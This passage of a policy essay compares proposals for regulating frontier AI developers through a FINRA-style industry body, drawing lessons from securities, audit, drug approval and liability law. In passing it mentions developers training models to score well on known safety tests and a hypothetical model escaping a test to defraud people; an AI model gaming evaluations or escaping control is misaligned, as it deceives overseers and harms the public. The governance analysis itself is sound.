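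| Proposal | Who would govern the body | Would review be compulsory? | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | One director per developer, plus independent directors | Yes, by statute | A new agency |
| Hassabis, July | A board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Voluntary at first, then a condition of entering the US market | The federal government; he names no agency |
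| Bessent's plan, July | Unclear, but with AI and financial companies involved | Unclear | The SEC |
| Thomas, late July | Directors elected by developers, outnumbered by independent ones | Yes, by statute | An agency in the Commerce Department |

Congress had created none of these bodies by early December, and the White House was relying on the voluntary accord it signed with developers in September.

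### Thomas's design

Thomas's second article is the most detailed of the plans. He gave up on one board seat per developer because it would make the board too large and let a single company push for rules that hurt its rivals. Developers would instead elect some governors, and independent governors would outnumber those elected by developers by two or three. FINRA has a similar balance, with 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A new governor would need a majority in both groups and would serve for more than four years. Only the board could remove its members, though the supervising agency could veto new ones.

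The double majority should keep out people the industry considers ignorant or hostile. But it also lets developers block the governors meant to check them, so a tough candidate might never get a seat.

Thomas expects the board to write as few rules as it can unless someone pressures it. The agency could therefore request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the board's response was inadequate. Every rule would need the agency's approval. Because existing members would have an interest in setting the membership threshold in their own favor, the agency would also decide which companies had to join, starting with any that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

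Enforcement would consist mostly of inspections. Staff would examine how a developer selects data, trains its models and monitors them after release. Even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. Suppose a model scores above the limit on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results. If the results were poor, it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the agency could suspend the model or impose a large fine on the developer. The private body would handle lighter penalties, such as extra testing, but the agency could act by itself if the body did nothing.

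A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund all this. Thomas prefers it to membership fees because it would make the body less dependent on any one developer. But the levy would not fully separate the body's funders from the developers, since Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including industry funding, faster rulemaking and salaries of a million dollars, but he doesn't expect it to. His case for copying FINRA therefore rests partly on his judgement of American politics, and a country that already pays its technical officials well would have less reason to copy it.

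### Where the comparison holds

Securities regulation relies on several conditions that frontier AI may not meet.

| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| The regulator oversees many similar firms and transactions | No, but closer supervision can make up for much of the difference |
| Money can repair most of the harm | Only for the smaller harms |
| The people at risk chose to take part | Often not |
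| Disclosure lets people protect themselves | Rarely for the public; it could work for a regulator |
| Auditors have accepted standards | For procedures, to some extent; not yet for safety |
| Private lawsuits back up the regulator | For smaller harms |
| The regulator controls access to the market | For companies, but not for models that people have already downloaded |

FINRA's thousands of members do similar work every day, so an inspector soon learns to recognize an unusual trade. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. Their models differ, each company releases only a few a year, and there is no long record of past failures. INSEAD Knowledge adds that financial regulators at least understand the types of risk their industry faces, whereas AI has many "unknown unknowns".

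Having few members also makes supervision easier. Bernie Madoff hid a huge fraud among thousands of brokers, and Thomas points out that a frontier developer would have much more trouble hiding. But with so few members, the regulator would struggle to use its penalties. When FINRA expels a small broker, the customers can move their accounts. If a regulator suspended the main model of one of the largest developers, thousands of businesses might stop working properly within hours, so it would be reluctant to act. An AI body would need milder measures that it could use quickly, such as blocking one capability or one group of users.

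Most securities violations cause financial losses, so a regulator can do useful work afterward. FINRA can order a broker to repay a customer, and many of Madoff's victims eventually recovered much of what they had put in. A regulator can do much less after a pandemic or a permanent loss of control, which money can't repair. Thomas therefore wants testing before release and "circuit breakers" that stop a model once it is in use. The term comes from stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. A halt works there because prices stay where they are until trading resumes, but switching off a model doesn't stop an attacker who already has its instructions for a weapon.

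The comparison with securities regulation fails for the worst harms from frontier AI, and better penalties can't change that. It still holds when an AI agent loses a customer's money or a chatbot gives bad tax advice.

### People who never agreed to the risk

An investor decides whether to buy a share. Suppose the share will be worth 100 if the company succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the prospectus states a 10 percent chance of failure. Investors will offer about 90 or less, so the company pays for its own risk through a lower share price. The regulator's main task is to make sure the company discloses that risk honestly.

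Disclosure affects the price only when the buyer bears the risk. Suppose a model saves each of a million users 10 dollars a month but carries a small chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. If the developer publishes that chance, users who care only about their own gain will keep paying. The people who might be hurt can read the disclosure too, but they can't respond by cancelling because they aren't customers.

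Investors avoid an unregistered broker because they could lose their own savings, but someone planning a cyberattack would prefer an AI model with weaker safeguards. Gruver, a retired partner at Goldman Sachs, overlooks this difference when he argues that nobody would use an AI product from outside a self-regulatory body, just as no investor would use a broker outside FINRA.

Publishing the details can also be dangerous. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) observe that no FINRA inspection has ever produced information that was a national security asset. A body that tests every frontier model would have records of how each one could help an attacker, and foreign spies would want them. They recommend three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer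 and classified details for people with clearance.

Disclosure would still be useful for frontier AI, but it would have a smaller audience. In securities markets, millions of investors, analysts and journalists read what companies publish, and some of them spot what the regulator missed. In AI, much of the evidence would go only to officials and a few evaluators, so the regulatory body would have to act on it because nobody else could.

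Nguyen and colleagues also want public interest organisations and allied governments to have seats on the body. Bystanders can't protect themselves by refusing to buy, so representation is one of the few ways to give them a say. A couple of seats won't mean the public has consented in the way an investor does, but FINRA's public governors are a workable precedent.

### What an auditor can check

Company audits are a closer model for AI than stockbroking, because an auditor examines what a company has produced and reports to people outside it. An auditor can compare the accounts with evidence that the company doesn't control, such as a bank's records, a customer's confirmation of a debt or the goods in a warehouse. Samples work well too. If 5 percent of a company's invoices are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one:

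1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

Dangerous failures of an AI model may be far rarer. If a model fails dangerously once in a million conversations, testers would need about 3 million random conversations for the same 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. A model that has a billion conversations a month would fail about a thousand times a month. Testers can improve their odds by looking where they expect trouble, but attackers look there too and may know tricks that the testers don't. Accounts also describe a past year, while a safety test has to predict what a model will do for people who haven't used it yet.

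Nguyen and colleagues conclude that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once they all reach top scores, results often lack uncertainty estimates, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the model. They would certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of one model's results on one day, and would describe early findings as provisional.

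Securities regulation also began before audits were mature. In late 1938, four years after Congress created the SEC, investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported about $19 million of inventory and customer debts that didn't exist. Its auditors had signed the accounts without inspecting the inventory. The profession then made it normal practice to observe inventory counts and to ask customers to confirm what they owed. So the lack of agreed tests is not a reason to delay creating an AI regulator. But investors could survive a few bad audits while accountants learned. Learning that slowly would be much riskier with a model that could help start a pandemic.

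Auditors could already check whether a developer does what it has promised. Gadinis wants an independent board to set the standard for such audits. An auditor who compared Anthropic's logs with its policy might have noticed that filters against biological weapons were not running on contractors' chats. The auditor would not have needed a theory of what makes a model safe. But customers and politicians might mistake a clean report on procedures for a promise that the model is safe.

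**Who pays the evaluator?** Companies choose and pay their auditors, and before 2008 banks paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their mortgage bonds highly. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a similar reason to be generous. Nguyen and colleagues therefore want to split the work in three. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, developers would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. They don't think a majority of independent directors is enough, because those directors can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

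A contract lasting several years would also tie funding to access. At present a developer can let an evaluator see a model under a confidentiality agreement and then refuse the next time. Under the contract, the developer would promise both funding and access, including to unreleased models, and could not quietly withdraw either. A statute would be stronger, since a contract binds only developers that sign it. Hassabis partly addresses the problem of developers training their models to do well on known tests. He would have the body write its own tests and keep them secret, though at first it would develop them in consultation with the developers.

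### Lawsuits and borders

Investors can sue as well as rely on the SEC and FINRA. After Enron collapsed, its investors recovered about $7.2 billion through a class action, mostly from banks that had done business with the company. A share's price makes such losses fairly easy to measure, and American courts let investors presume in many fraud cases that the market price reflected the false statement. A person injured with a model's help has no comparably easy way to prove causation. Lawsuits could still address some of the ordinary harms that an AI regulator missed, but not catastrophes whose damages no developer could pay.

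Borders cause a different problem. A foreign company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to accept American rules, though it had no vote on them. Thomas would treat foreign AI companies the same way, barring cloud providers and resellers from offering a foreign model until the body had certified the American version. That would cover most businesses, but a determined individual could still reach an uncertified model abroad.

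For open-weight models, which anyone can download, he proposes a public register. The government would pay to test each model, and a company that used a registered one would attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. Honest companies would probably comply, but an attacker would not register, and no regulator can recall the copies already on people's computers. Securities law has no equivalent problem, because an unregistered share sold in another country doesn't usually endanger people who never bought it.

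Strict American rules could also drive customers to foreign models. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model in July, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, complained that America was "tying itself in knots". An American regulator has power over companies that want American customers, but it can't control dangerous models everywhere. Google's idea of countries recognising each other's tests would help only if other governments tested properly and agreed on what should fail.

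The comparison also fits unreleased models poorly. A private company that never offers shares to the public can avoid most securities disclosure, which is sensible because the public hasn't bought anything. But an AI model can break into computers or leak from a company before any customer has used it. Hassabis's review happens shortly before release. Thomas covers models that developers use internally, which fits the risk better but departs further from securities law.

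### Can an industry police itself?

FINRA's own record is open to some criticism. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply properly. For example, a fine of 5 million dollars every five years costs an average of 1 million a year, so a company that would have to spend 3 million a year on compliance saves 2 million a year by breaking the rules. Fortune (2026) also reported that FINRA did not apply its "restricted" label for risky brokers to any broker in the first year it had the power to do so. A consultancy that advises securities litigation firms thought that at least 13 deserved it.

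An older case concerns collusion among Nasdaq dealers, who in the early 1990s quoted prices in eighths of a dollar but avoided the odd eighths for many large companies' shares. That kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more when it might have been 12.5 cents, a difference of $125 on 1,000 shares. The dealers' own association was supposed to be supervising them, but it was researchers who exposed the pattern in 1994. The SEC then required more outsiders on the association's board. A dozen AI developers meeting regularly to discuss safety could also discuss prices or release dates, so an antitrust exemption for these meetings would need to be narrow.

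Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026) that an industry body can be one part of AI regulation but never the whole. He also warns against locking in a system that serves a few existing companies and their investors. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, similarly argues for putting the public interest first.

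The years before the 2008 crisis support their caution. In 2004 the SEC let the five largest American investment banks volunteer to have their whole groups supervised. In return they could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. By the end of September 2008 one had gone bankrupt, two had sold themselves or agreed to, and the other two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC closed the programme, and its chairman said that voluntary regulation had failed. As in frontier AI, a few powerful firms supplied the main evidence of their own safety. The programme's failure counts against Hassabis's voluntary stage more than against Thomas's design, which has compulsory membership and an agency that can act when the private body doesn't. The SEC ran the programme, so putting a government agency in charge is not enough either.

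Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same system. In the 1930s SEC chairman William O. Douglas wanted exchanges to take the lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". Self-regulation fell short, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and rewrite the exchanges' rules. Frazier expects a similar body for AI to drift towards federal control in the same way. He prefers specialised evaluators that compete with one another, with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) setting a minimum standard for all of them.

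Competition among evaluators might produce better tests, but developers could also choose the most lenient evaluator, as Frazier recognises. His history also shows why the public supervisor should have strong powers from the start. Congress tightened control over the exchanges after seeing them fail, and it had four decades to do so. The Washington Legal Foundation would reject the structure on constitutional grounds. It also complains that people FINRA investigates lack the full protection of the Bill of Rights, a problem that a new statute could fix more easily.

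### Approval before sale, as for medicines

Hassabis compares his proposed oversight body to FINRA, but a model that must pass a test before anyone can sell it has more in common with a new medicine. Securities law lets a company sell risky shares if it describes them truthfully, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse a medicine even if the maker has disclosed every danger.

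The FDA acquired these powers after disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common drug after checking its taste, smell and appearance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, but gave the agency only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials to show that new drugs worked.

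Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in his history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), that control over entry to the market gives the agency influence far beyond its formal orders. Companies plan years of research to satisfy it, because a refusal shuts their product out of the whole market. An AI regulator with the same power could get developers to invest in better safety tests. Under a disclosure rule, they would have less reason to, since they could report that the existing tests were inconclusive and release the model.

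*Certified Safe* (2024) turns this into a procedure for AI, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A developer planning to train a model above a large computing threshold would first need permission and have to describe the model, its expected capabilities and the security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model had to meet, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would set the conditions for its use and the ongoing safeguards.

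Because the procedure starts before training, it covers theft and internal use, which a check at release would miss. It also suits an industry with few products, since the regulator can negotiate each list separately. But someone must know what belongs on the list and which experiments would prove each item. *Certified Safe* counts both problems among its five main challenges, along with secret deployment, a computing threshold that may catch harmless models, and the burden on innovation. Its most urgent recommendations are better evaluations, clearer conditions for release and better ways to track computing power, so even this detailed plan starts with work that nobody has finished.

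Medical trials can miss rare side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. Regulators accept this because a rare side effect normally harms patients one at a time, and they can withdraw the drug when reports accumulate. A dangerous AI model could do most of its damage in one event. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell also doubted that the medical approach would transfer easily to AI. They found the regulated product hard to define, since several companies may build and adapt one system, and they found it hard to assign odds to harms that nobody has seen. They hoped that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation would reduce some of these problems.

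The regulator must also decide which products need approval. A pill is fairly easy to define, but companies can combine an AI model with tools, retrain it or give it more computing time after release. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* describes alternatives to a single threshold, such as sorting systems by risk or giving separate duties to each company in the supply chain. Requiring new approval after every small change would soon create a long backlog, but if the regulator never required it, the model on the market could eventually bear little resemblance to the one approved.

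Hassabis's 30 days would have to be long enough for testers to find a serious problem and for the developer to fix it. He doesn't say what would happen if the testers ran out of time. Under the American drug law of 1938, a medicine could go on sale if the FDA had not objected by the deadline. The same default for AI would favour developers whose models were the hardest to understand. A safer version would let the regulator extend the review for specific reasons, or allow release to a few monitored customers while the tests continued.

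## How to combine advance rules with liability

A regulator's decision to allow a model onto the market does not settle who pays if the model later hurts someone. Car makers, for example, have to meet safety standards and still face lawsuits over crashes. A society might want both advance rules and liability.

Two firms each risk causing a harm of 100. One has assets of 100 and the other has 20. A first precaution costs 5 and cuts the chance of harm from 20 to 5 percent. It saves the rich firm an expected 15 in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit is enough to make that firm take it. The poor firm can't lose more than 20, so the precaution saves it only 3, and it won't spend the 5 unless a rule requires it. A second precaution, which the rule doesn't require, costs 2 and cuts the chance from 5 to 1 percent. The rich firm takes it too because it saves 4, but the poor firm doesn't because it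 would save only 0.8.

The table adds each firm's spending on precautions to the harm that society can still expect.

| Legal arrangement | Rich firm | Poor firm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| A rule requiring the first precaution, no lawsuits | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The same rule, with lawsuits | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| A rule requiring both precautions | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The last row shows the limits of the argument. A regulator who knew about the second precaution, and knew it was worth its cost at both firms, could require it. Lawsuits help only when the firm knows more than the regulator, for instance because its engineers found the precaution last month.

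### What makes the combination better

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, gave this argument its first formal proof. In his model, firms differ in the harm, h, that an accident would cause. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only the range, so it has to set one standard for everyone. Used alone, the best standard suits the average firm and is too strict for some and too lax for others. Lawsuits adjust to each firm, but they are too weak. A firm with assets y, facing a chance p of being sued after an accident, chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

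x + r(x) × p × min(h, y)

where r(x) is the chance of an accident. Society would want it to minimise x + r(x) × h. The firm therefore takes too little care if p is below 1 or if it could not pay for the whole harm.

When a rule and liability both apply, each firm spends the larger of what the rule requires and what the threat of a lawsuit makes worthwhile. The regulator can then relax the rule, because the more dangerous firms will exceed it anyway and the less dangerous ones will save money. In the working-paper version of *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) calculated how far to relax it for firms whose accidents would cost between $10,000 and $100,000. In his model, the best rule without lawsuits requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

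| Each firm's assets | Chance of a suit | Better policy if used alone | Best rule alongside lawsuits | Firms that would otherwise spend less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Lawsuits | $70 | Those with harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Lawsuits | $76 | Those with harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | The rule | $86.12 | All of them |

In the bottom row, lawsuits are so weak that no firm does more than the rule requires, and they add nothing to it.

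Shavell also considered a danger that the regulator understands better than the firms do. In the case with assets of $80,000, if the harm is $10,000 greater than firms expect, the best rule rises from $70 to $81. If it is $10,000 smaller, the regulator should set no rule, because lawsuits already make firms careful enough. An AI regulator might have this advantage if it had seen test results from several developers or intelligence reports about attackers.

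Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that some lawsuits are never brought or that firms go bankrupt. They relied instead on the uncertainty about the standard of care that Calfee and Craswell had studied. In a 1987 working paper with the same title, Kolstad and colleagues proved that firms take too little care when this uncertainty is great and too much when it is slight. They suggested genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as one of slight uncertainty. Adding a rule always increases care, so it helps when firms take too little and makes matters worse when they already take too much.

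They also found that the rule should require less care than is ideal. Suppose the ideal amount of care is 10 and lawsuits alone produce 7. A rule requiring 8 might raise care to 10, because firms expect courts to require more than the regulator does, while a rule requiring 10 would push it above 10. This result depends on the strong assumption that firms believe the court's standard will always be above the rule, so a firm that does exactly what the rule requires is certain to be found negligent after an accident. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, added a mild premise to complete the argument.

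Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected to both models. In Kolstad and colleagues' model, the regulator could achieve the ideal amount of care with a rule alone, so the model does not explain why anyone would keep lawsuits. In Shavell's, courts fail to adjust damages for injurers who are never sued, although they could double the damages if only half of injurers face a suit. Schmitz showed that if courts make this correction and all firms are equally wealthy, combining rules with liability is never better than using the more effective one alone. The combination can help if firms differ in wealth and enough of them are poor, because the rule then controls the poor firms and lawsuits control the rich ones. The two-firm example follows this reasoning.

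Shavell's assumption looks more realistic for AI than Schmitz allows. The Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages restrict how far a court can multiply an award, and no multiplier helps if nobody can trace an attack to a model. Schmitz also concedes that his result no longer holds if the regulator can set different rules for poor and rich firms. That might be legally awkward, but it may be possible with only a handful of developers.

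In all three models, the drafter should usually set a lower standard than would be right without lawsuits. The exception is a harm no developer could pay for, such as a pandemic. Even the richest developer is then in the position of the poor firm, so the rule has to be as strict as it would be without lawsuits.

### Should compliance protect a developer?

A legislature that uses both advance rules and liability has to decide what happens when a developer follows the rules and still causes harm. It can make compliance a full defence, let the court treat it as evidence of care, or give it no effect.

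A full defence removes the rich firm's reason to take the second precaution, which raises the total cost in the example from 18 back to 20. It also changes how strict the rule should be, because if no firm has a reason to exceed the rule, the rule itself must require the ideal amount of care. An AI regulator may not know enough to set such a rule.

The best argument for a full defence is that lawsuits would otherwise keep some useful products off the market. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009), courts sometimes hold safe firms liable by mistake, and firms earn less from a product than society gains from it. Suppose a safe product is worth 100 to society but earns its developer only 30. If the developer expects to lose 40 to mistaken judgments, it will not sell the product. A regulator could fix this by examining the product first and shielding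 it from suits.

Regulators make mistakes too. Suppose the regulator wrongly clears a dangerous product that also earns 30 but would face 160 in expected damages. Full immunity would bring that product to market as well. Cutting damages to a quarter would bring only the safe product to market, because its expected damages would fall to 10, while the dangerous product's would still be 40. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that full immunity is best if the regulator never clears an unsafe firm or if even unsafe firms do more good than harm, and that reduced damages are better otherwise. They think full immunity might suit vaccines and other medicines but not aircraft. Full immunity is a poor fit for frontier models for now, because evaluators can't reliably tell when a model is safe and one mistake could do enormous harm.

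American courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of care but let the jury find that a careful company would have done more. This suits a field in which rules go out of date quickly, because a developer that learned of a new danger in March could not defend itself in June just by passing a test the regulator had chosen in January. But it also lets a jury second-guess the regulator, so developers get less certainty. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it complied. That preserves its full incentive to go beyond the rule, but also the full risk that liability will drive out useful products.

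### Does breaking the rule settle the case?

In most American states, a company that breaks a safety statute without a good excuse is automatically negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), a storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens required by law. The owner sued and lost, because Parliament had required pens in order to stop disease from spreading, not to keep sheep on board.

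The victim must still prove that the breach caused the injury. If a law required filters against biological weapons on every account and an attacker used an unfiltered account, the missing filter could establish negligence. A late incident report probably would not, unless an earlier one would have prevented the attack.

Settling even one disputed question can change a firm's decision. In the earlier example of a plaintiff with five disputed questions, a clear rule that settled whether the developer was careless would raise the plaintiff's chance of winning from 17 to 24 percent. That would be enough to deter the firm in the unsafe-shortcut example.

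The legislature can also let victims sue under the statute itself. The Securities Act of 1933 did this for buyers misled by a registration statement, and it spared most of them from proving fraud. Private suits can also enforce a rule when the agency is short of money or captured by the industry it regulates. But damages can become excessive if victims can collect a fixed sum for each breach without showing any loss. Illinois's biometric privacy law allowed $1,000 or more per violation. In 2023 the state's highest court held that each scan of an employee's finger could be a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it might owe over $17 billion. The next year, the state legislature limited recovery to one award per person. For frontier AI, a right to sue would work better for safety duties, with proof of actual harm, than for paperwork requirements.

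### Federal rules and state lawsuits

Depending on its wording, a federal statute can stop states from writing their own AI laws while still letting people sue under ordinary state tort law. The federal law on medical devices forbids additional state "requirements". In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court read that word to include duties under tort law, so it barred a suit over an FDA-approved heart catheter. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it let a widower sue over a boat motor without a propeller guard, because the boating statute displaced only a state "law or regulation". Federal law has no clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court upheld an award to a musician who had lost part of her arm after an injection of an approved medicine.

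Uniform national rules spare developers from meeting fifty different standards and stop a jury in one state from undoing a national regulator's judgement about costs and benefits. But if Congress displaces lawsuits before a working regulator is in place, it removes the existing deterrent without replacing it.

In June 2026 the House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would displace some state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and that states could not enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models". Negligence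 suits would have a good chance of surviving that wording because ordinary negligence law does not target AI, but a state statute that made frontier developers strictly liable might not survive it.

Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws too, but also to impose a duty of care on AI companies and create a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Depending on who may enforce it, a duty of care could support private suits or only action by an agency. Anthropic's proposed bill would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Such a threshold makes sense if ordinary lawsuits remain available for smaller harms.

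Other bills deal with liability directly. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if the developers publish details of how their models work. The AI LEAD Act, introduced the same year by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would by contrast treat AI systems as products under a federal liability law. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. She had co-written the June draft, so a legislator can evidently favour limits on state AI laws and still want more lawsuits. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks on the same day as Trahan's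 proposal.

None of this was close to becoming law in the autumn. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Making sure that someone can pay

Compulsory insurance addresses the poor firm's problem. If the firm had to insure against the full harm of 100, and the insurer could check its precautions and price the policy accordingly, each precaution would save the firm more in premiums than it cost. The total cost would then fall to 16, the same as under a rule requiring both precautions.

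Requiring developers to carry insurance would work only if insurers were willing to sell it. In the 1980s, uncertain liability left American vaccine makers, day-care providers and even towns struggling to buy cover (Ball, 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). A law requiring $10 billion of cover today would probably amount to a ban, since no insurer has offered a developer anything close to that.

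AI developers could pool their liability, as American nuclear plant operators do, to cover losses too large for one company to pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant operators buy about 500 million dollars of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to a total of roughly 16 billion dollars, beyond which the industry owes nothing. Five AI developers that each pledged 2 billion dollars could create a pool of 10 billion, and each would have a reason to watch the others. But each would bear only a fifth of any loss it caused within the pool, so it would have less reason to be careful itself unless careless members paid more.

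### Reports that become evidence

A duty to test models and report incidents can make later lawsuits more effective. If the law requires developers to study a danger, failing to study it is itself a breach, so they gain less by staying ignorant. The test results and incident reports also help plaintiffs who could not otherwise reconstruct what happened inside the company.

The drawback is that people write less candid reports if they expect them to be used in court. American aviation law compromises by barring lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, but courts admit its investigators' factual findings. An AI law could likewise give injured people the logs and test results while keeping the agency's conclusions about fault out of court.

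### Immunity in exchange for certification

Dean Ball wants to offer developers protection from lawsuits in return for accepting oversight. Under his plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. Developers could seek certification from one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits over harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own conduct, for example if a model escaped from a test and defrauded people.

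Ball argues that AI resembles electricity or the telephone network. Nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster made a call, and a developer of general intelligence could be said to foresee almost any crime. He also fears that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a phone company doesn't help write the fraudster's script. An AI developer decides what its model will refuse to do and can often monitor requests.

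The voluntary design causes a more serious problem. In the two-firm example, suppose all the harm comes from misuse and certification requires the first precaution.

| | Cost to the firm outside the scheme | Cost to the firm inside it | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich firm | 8 (both precautions, plus 1 in expected damages) | 5 | Joins and drops the second precaution |
| Poor firm | 4 (no precautions, only expected damages) | 5 | Stays out |

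The total cost to society is then 30, compared with 28 under lawsuits alone. If certification required both precautions, the rich firm would still join. The poor firm, which most needs a rule, would still stay out because it has the least to gain from immunity, so society would be no better off than before.

Uncertain law also makes immunity less attractive, because immunity is a strong reward only where developers already fear lawsuits. If victims won only 17 percent of their cases, the rich firm could skip both precautions and expect to pay 3.4, so it would not spend 5 on certification either. Ball could reply that companies will pay extra for certainty, that customers may insist on certified suppliers, and that competing certifiers may invent new precautions. These are real advantages that the example leaves out. He also argues that the present system is wasteful, since only about half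 of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims.

Ball would try to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier by letting the commission revoke a certifier's licence for negligence, which would end the immunity of all its clients. But revocation would also punish careful companies for a competitor's disaster, so the commission might hesitate to use it. A drafter would have to specify whether clients also lose immunity for harm that has already happened. If they don't, the developer responsible may keep its immunity for the disaster that exposed the certifier's negligence.

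Ball suggests softer versions of immunity. One would limit it to incidents below a threshold such as $500 million in property damage. That would remove the threat of lawsuits where it deters best, since large developers can pay for harms of that size. Under another, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This version is better because the rich firm would still have some reason to take the second precaution.

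### Registering models and agents

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes starting with the information governments need. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country and disclose each model's size, its training data, the tests they had run and what they knew about its capabilities and risks. They would not have to pass any test.

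Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work. Foreign developers would then need to register to reach those customers, and the government could halt a model's use by suspending its registration. Hadfield leaves open whether a company that downloads a model for internal use should also have to check, which she thinks depends on the risks of such models. She and her co-authors had suggested registering only models larger than GPT-4, and by her account open-weight models were still considerably smaller than that.

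The government would keep the disclosures confidential, so they would not directly help an injured person, but they would create a dated record of what the developer knew. A legislature could let courts order the release of the relevant parts after an injury, which would considerably strengthen deterrence with little harm to trade secrets.

Hadfield also proposes registering autonomous AI agents and linking each one to a person or company responsible for it. Someone cheated by an agent in a sale would then know whom to sue. This should make lawsuits more likely in ordinary commerce, where the other party can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent. It would help less with hacking, because victims don't get to check an intruder's registration.

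Hadfield, like Ball, wants licensed private regulators to compete for developers' business. Ball credits earlier work by Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as a major inspiration. But Hadfield would require every developer covered by the law to hire a private regulator, and would penalise those that didn't. That solves the problem of poor firms staying out, and the government doesn't have to offer immunity. The government would set the required outcomes, such as a model not making it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would revoke the licence of any private regulator whose methods failed to achieve them.

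That arrangement depends on the government being able to see the outcomes. It can count self-driving car crashes within months, but a private regulator with very poor tests might go decades without a pandemic, so the number of pandemics is no way to judge it. For the rarest harms, the government would have to retest some models itself, which would take much of the expertise that the private regulators were supposed to supply.

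## Who holds which powers over frontier AI at the end of 2026

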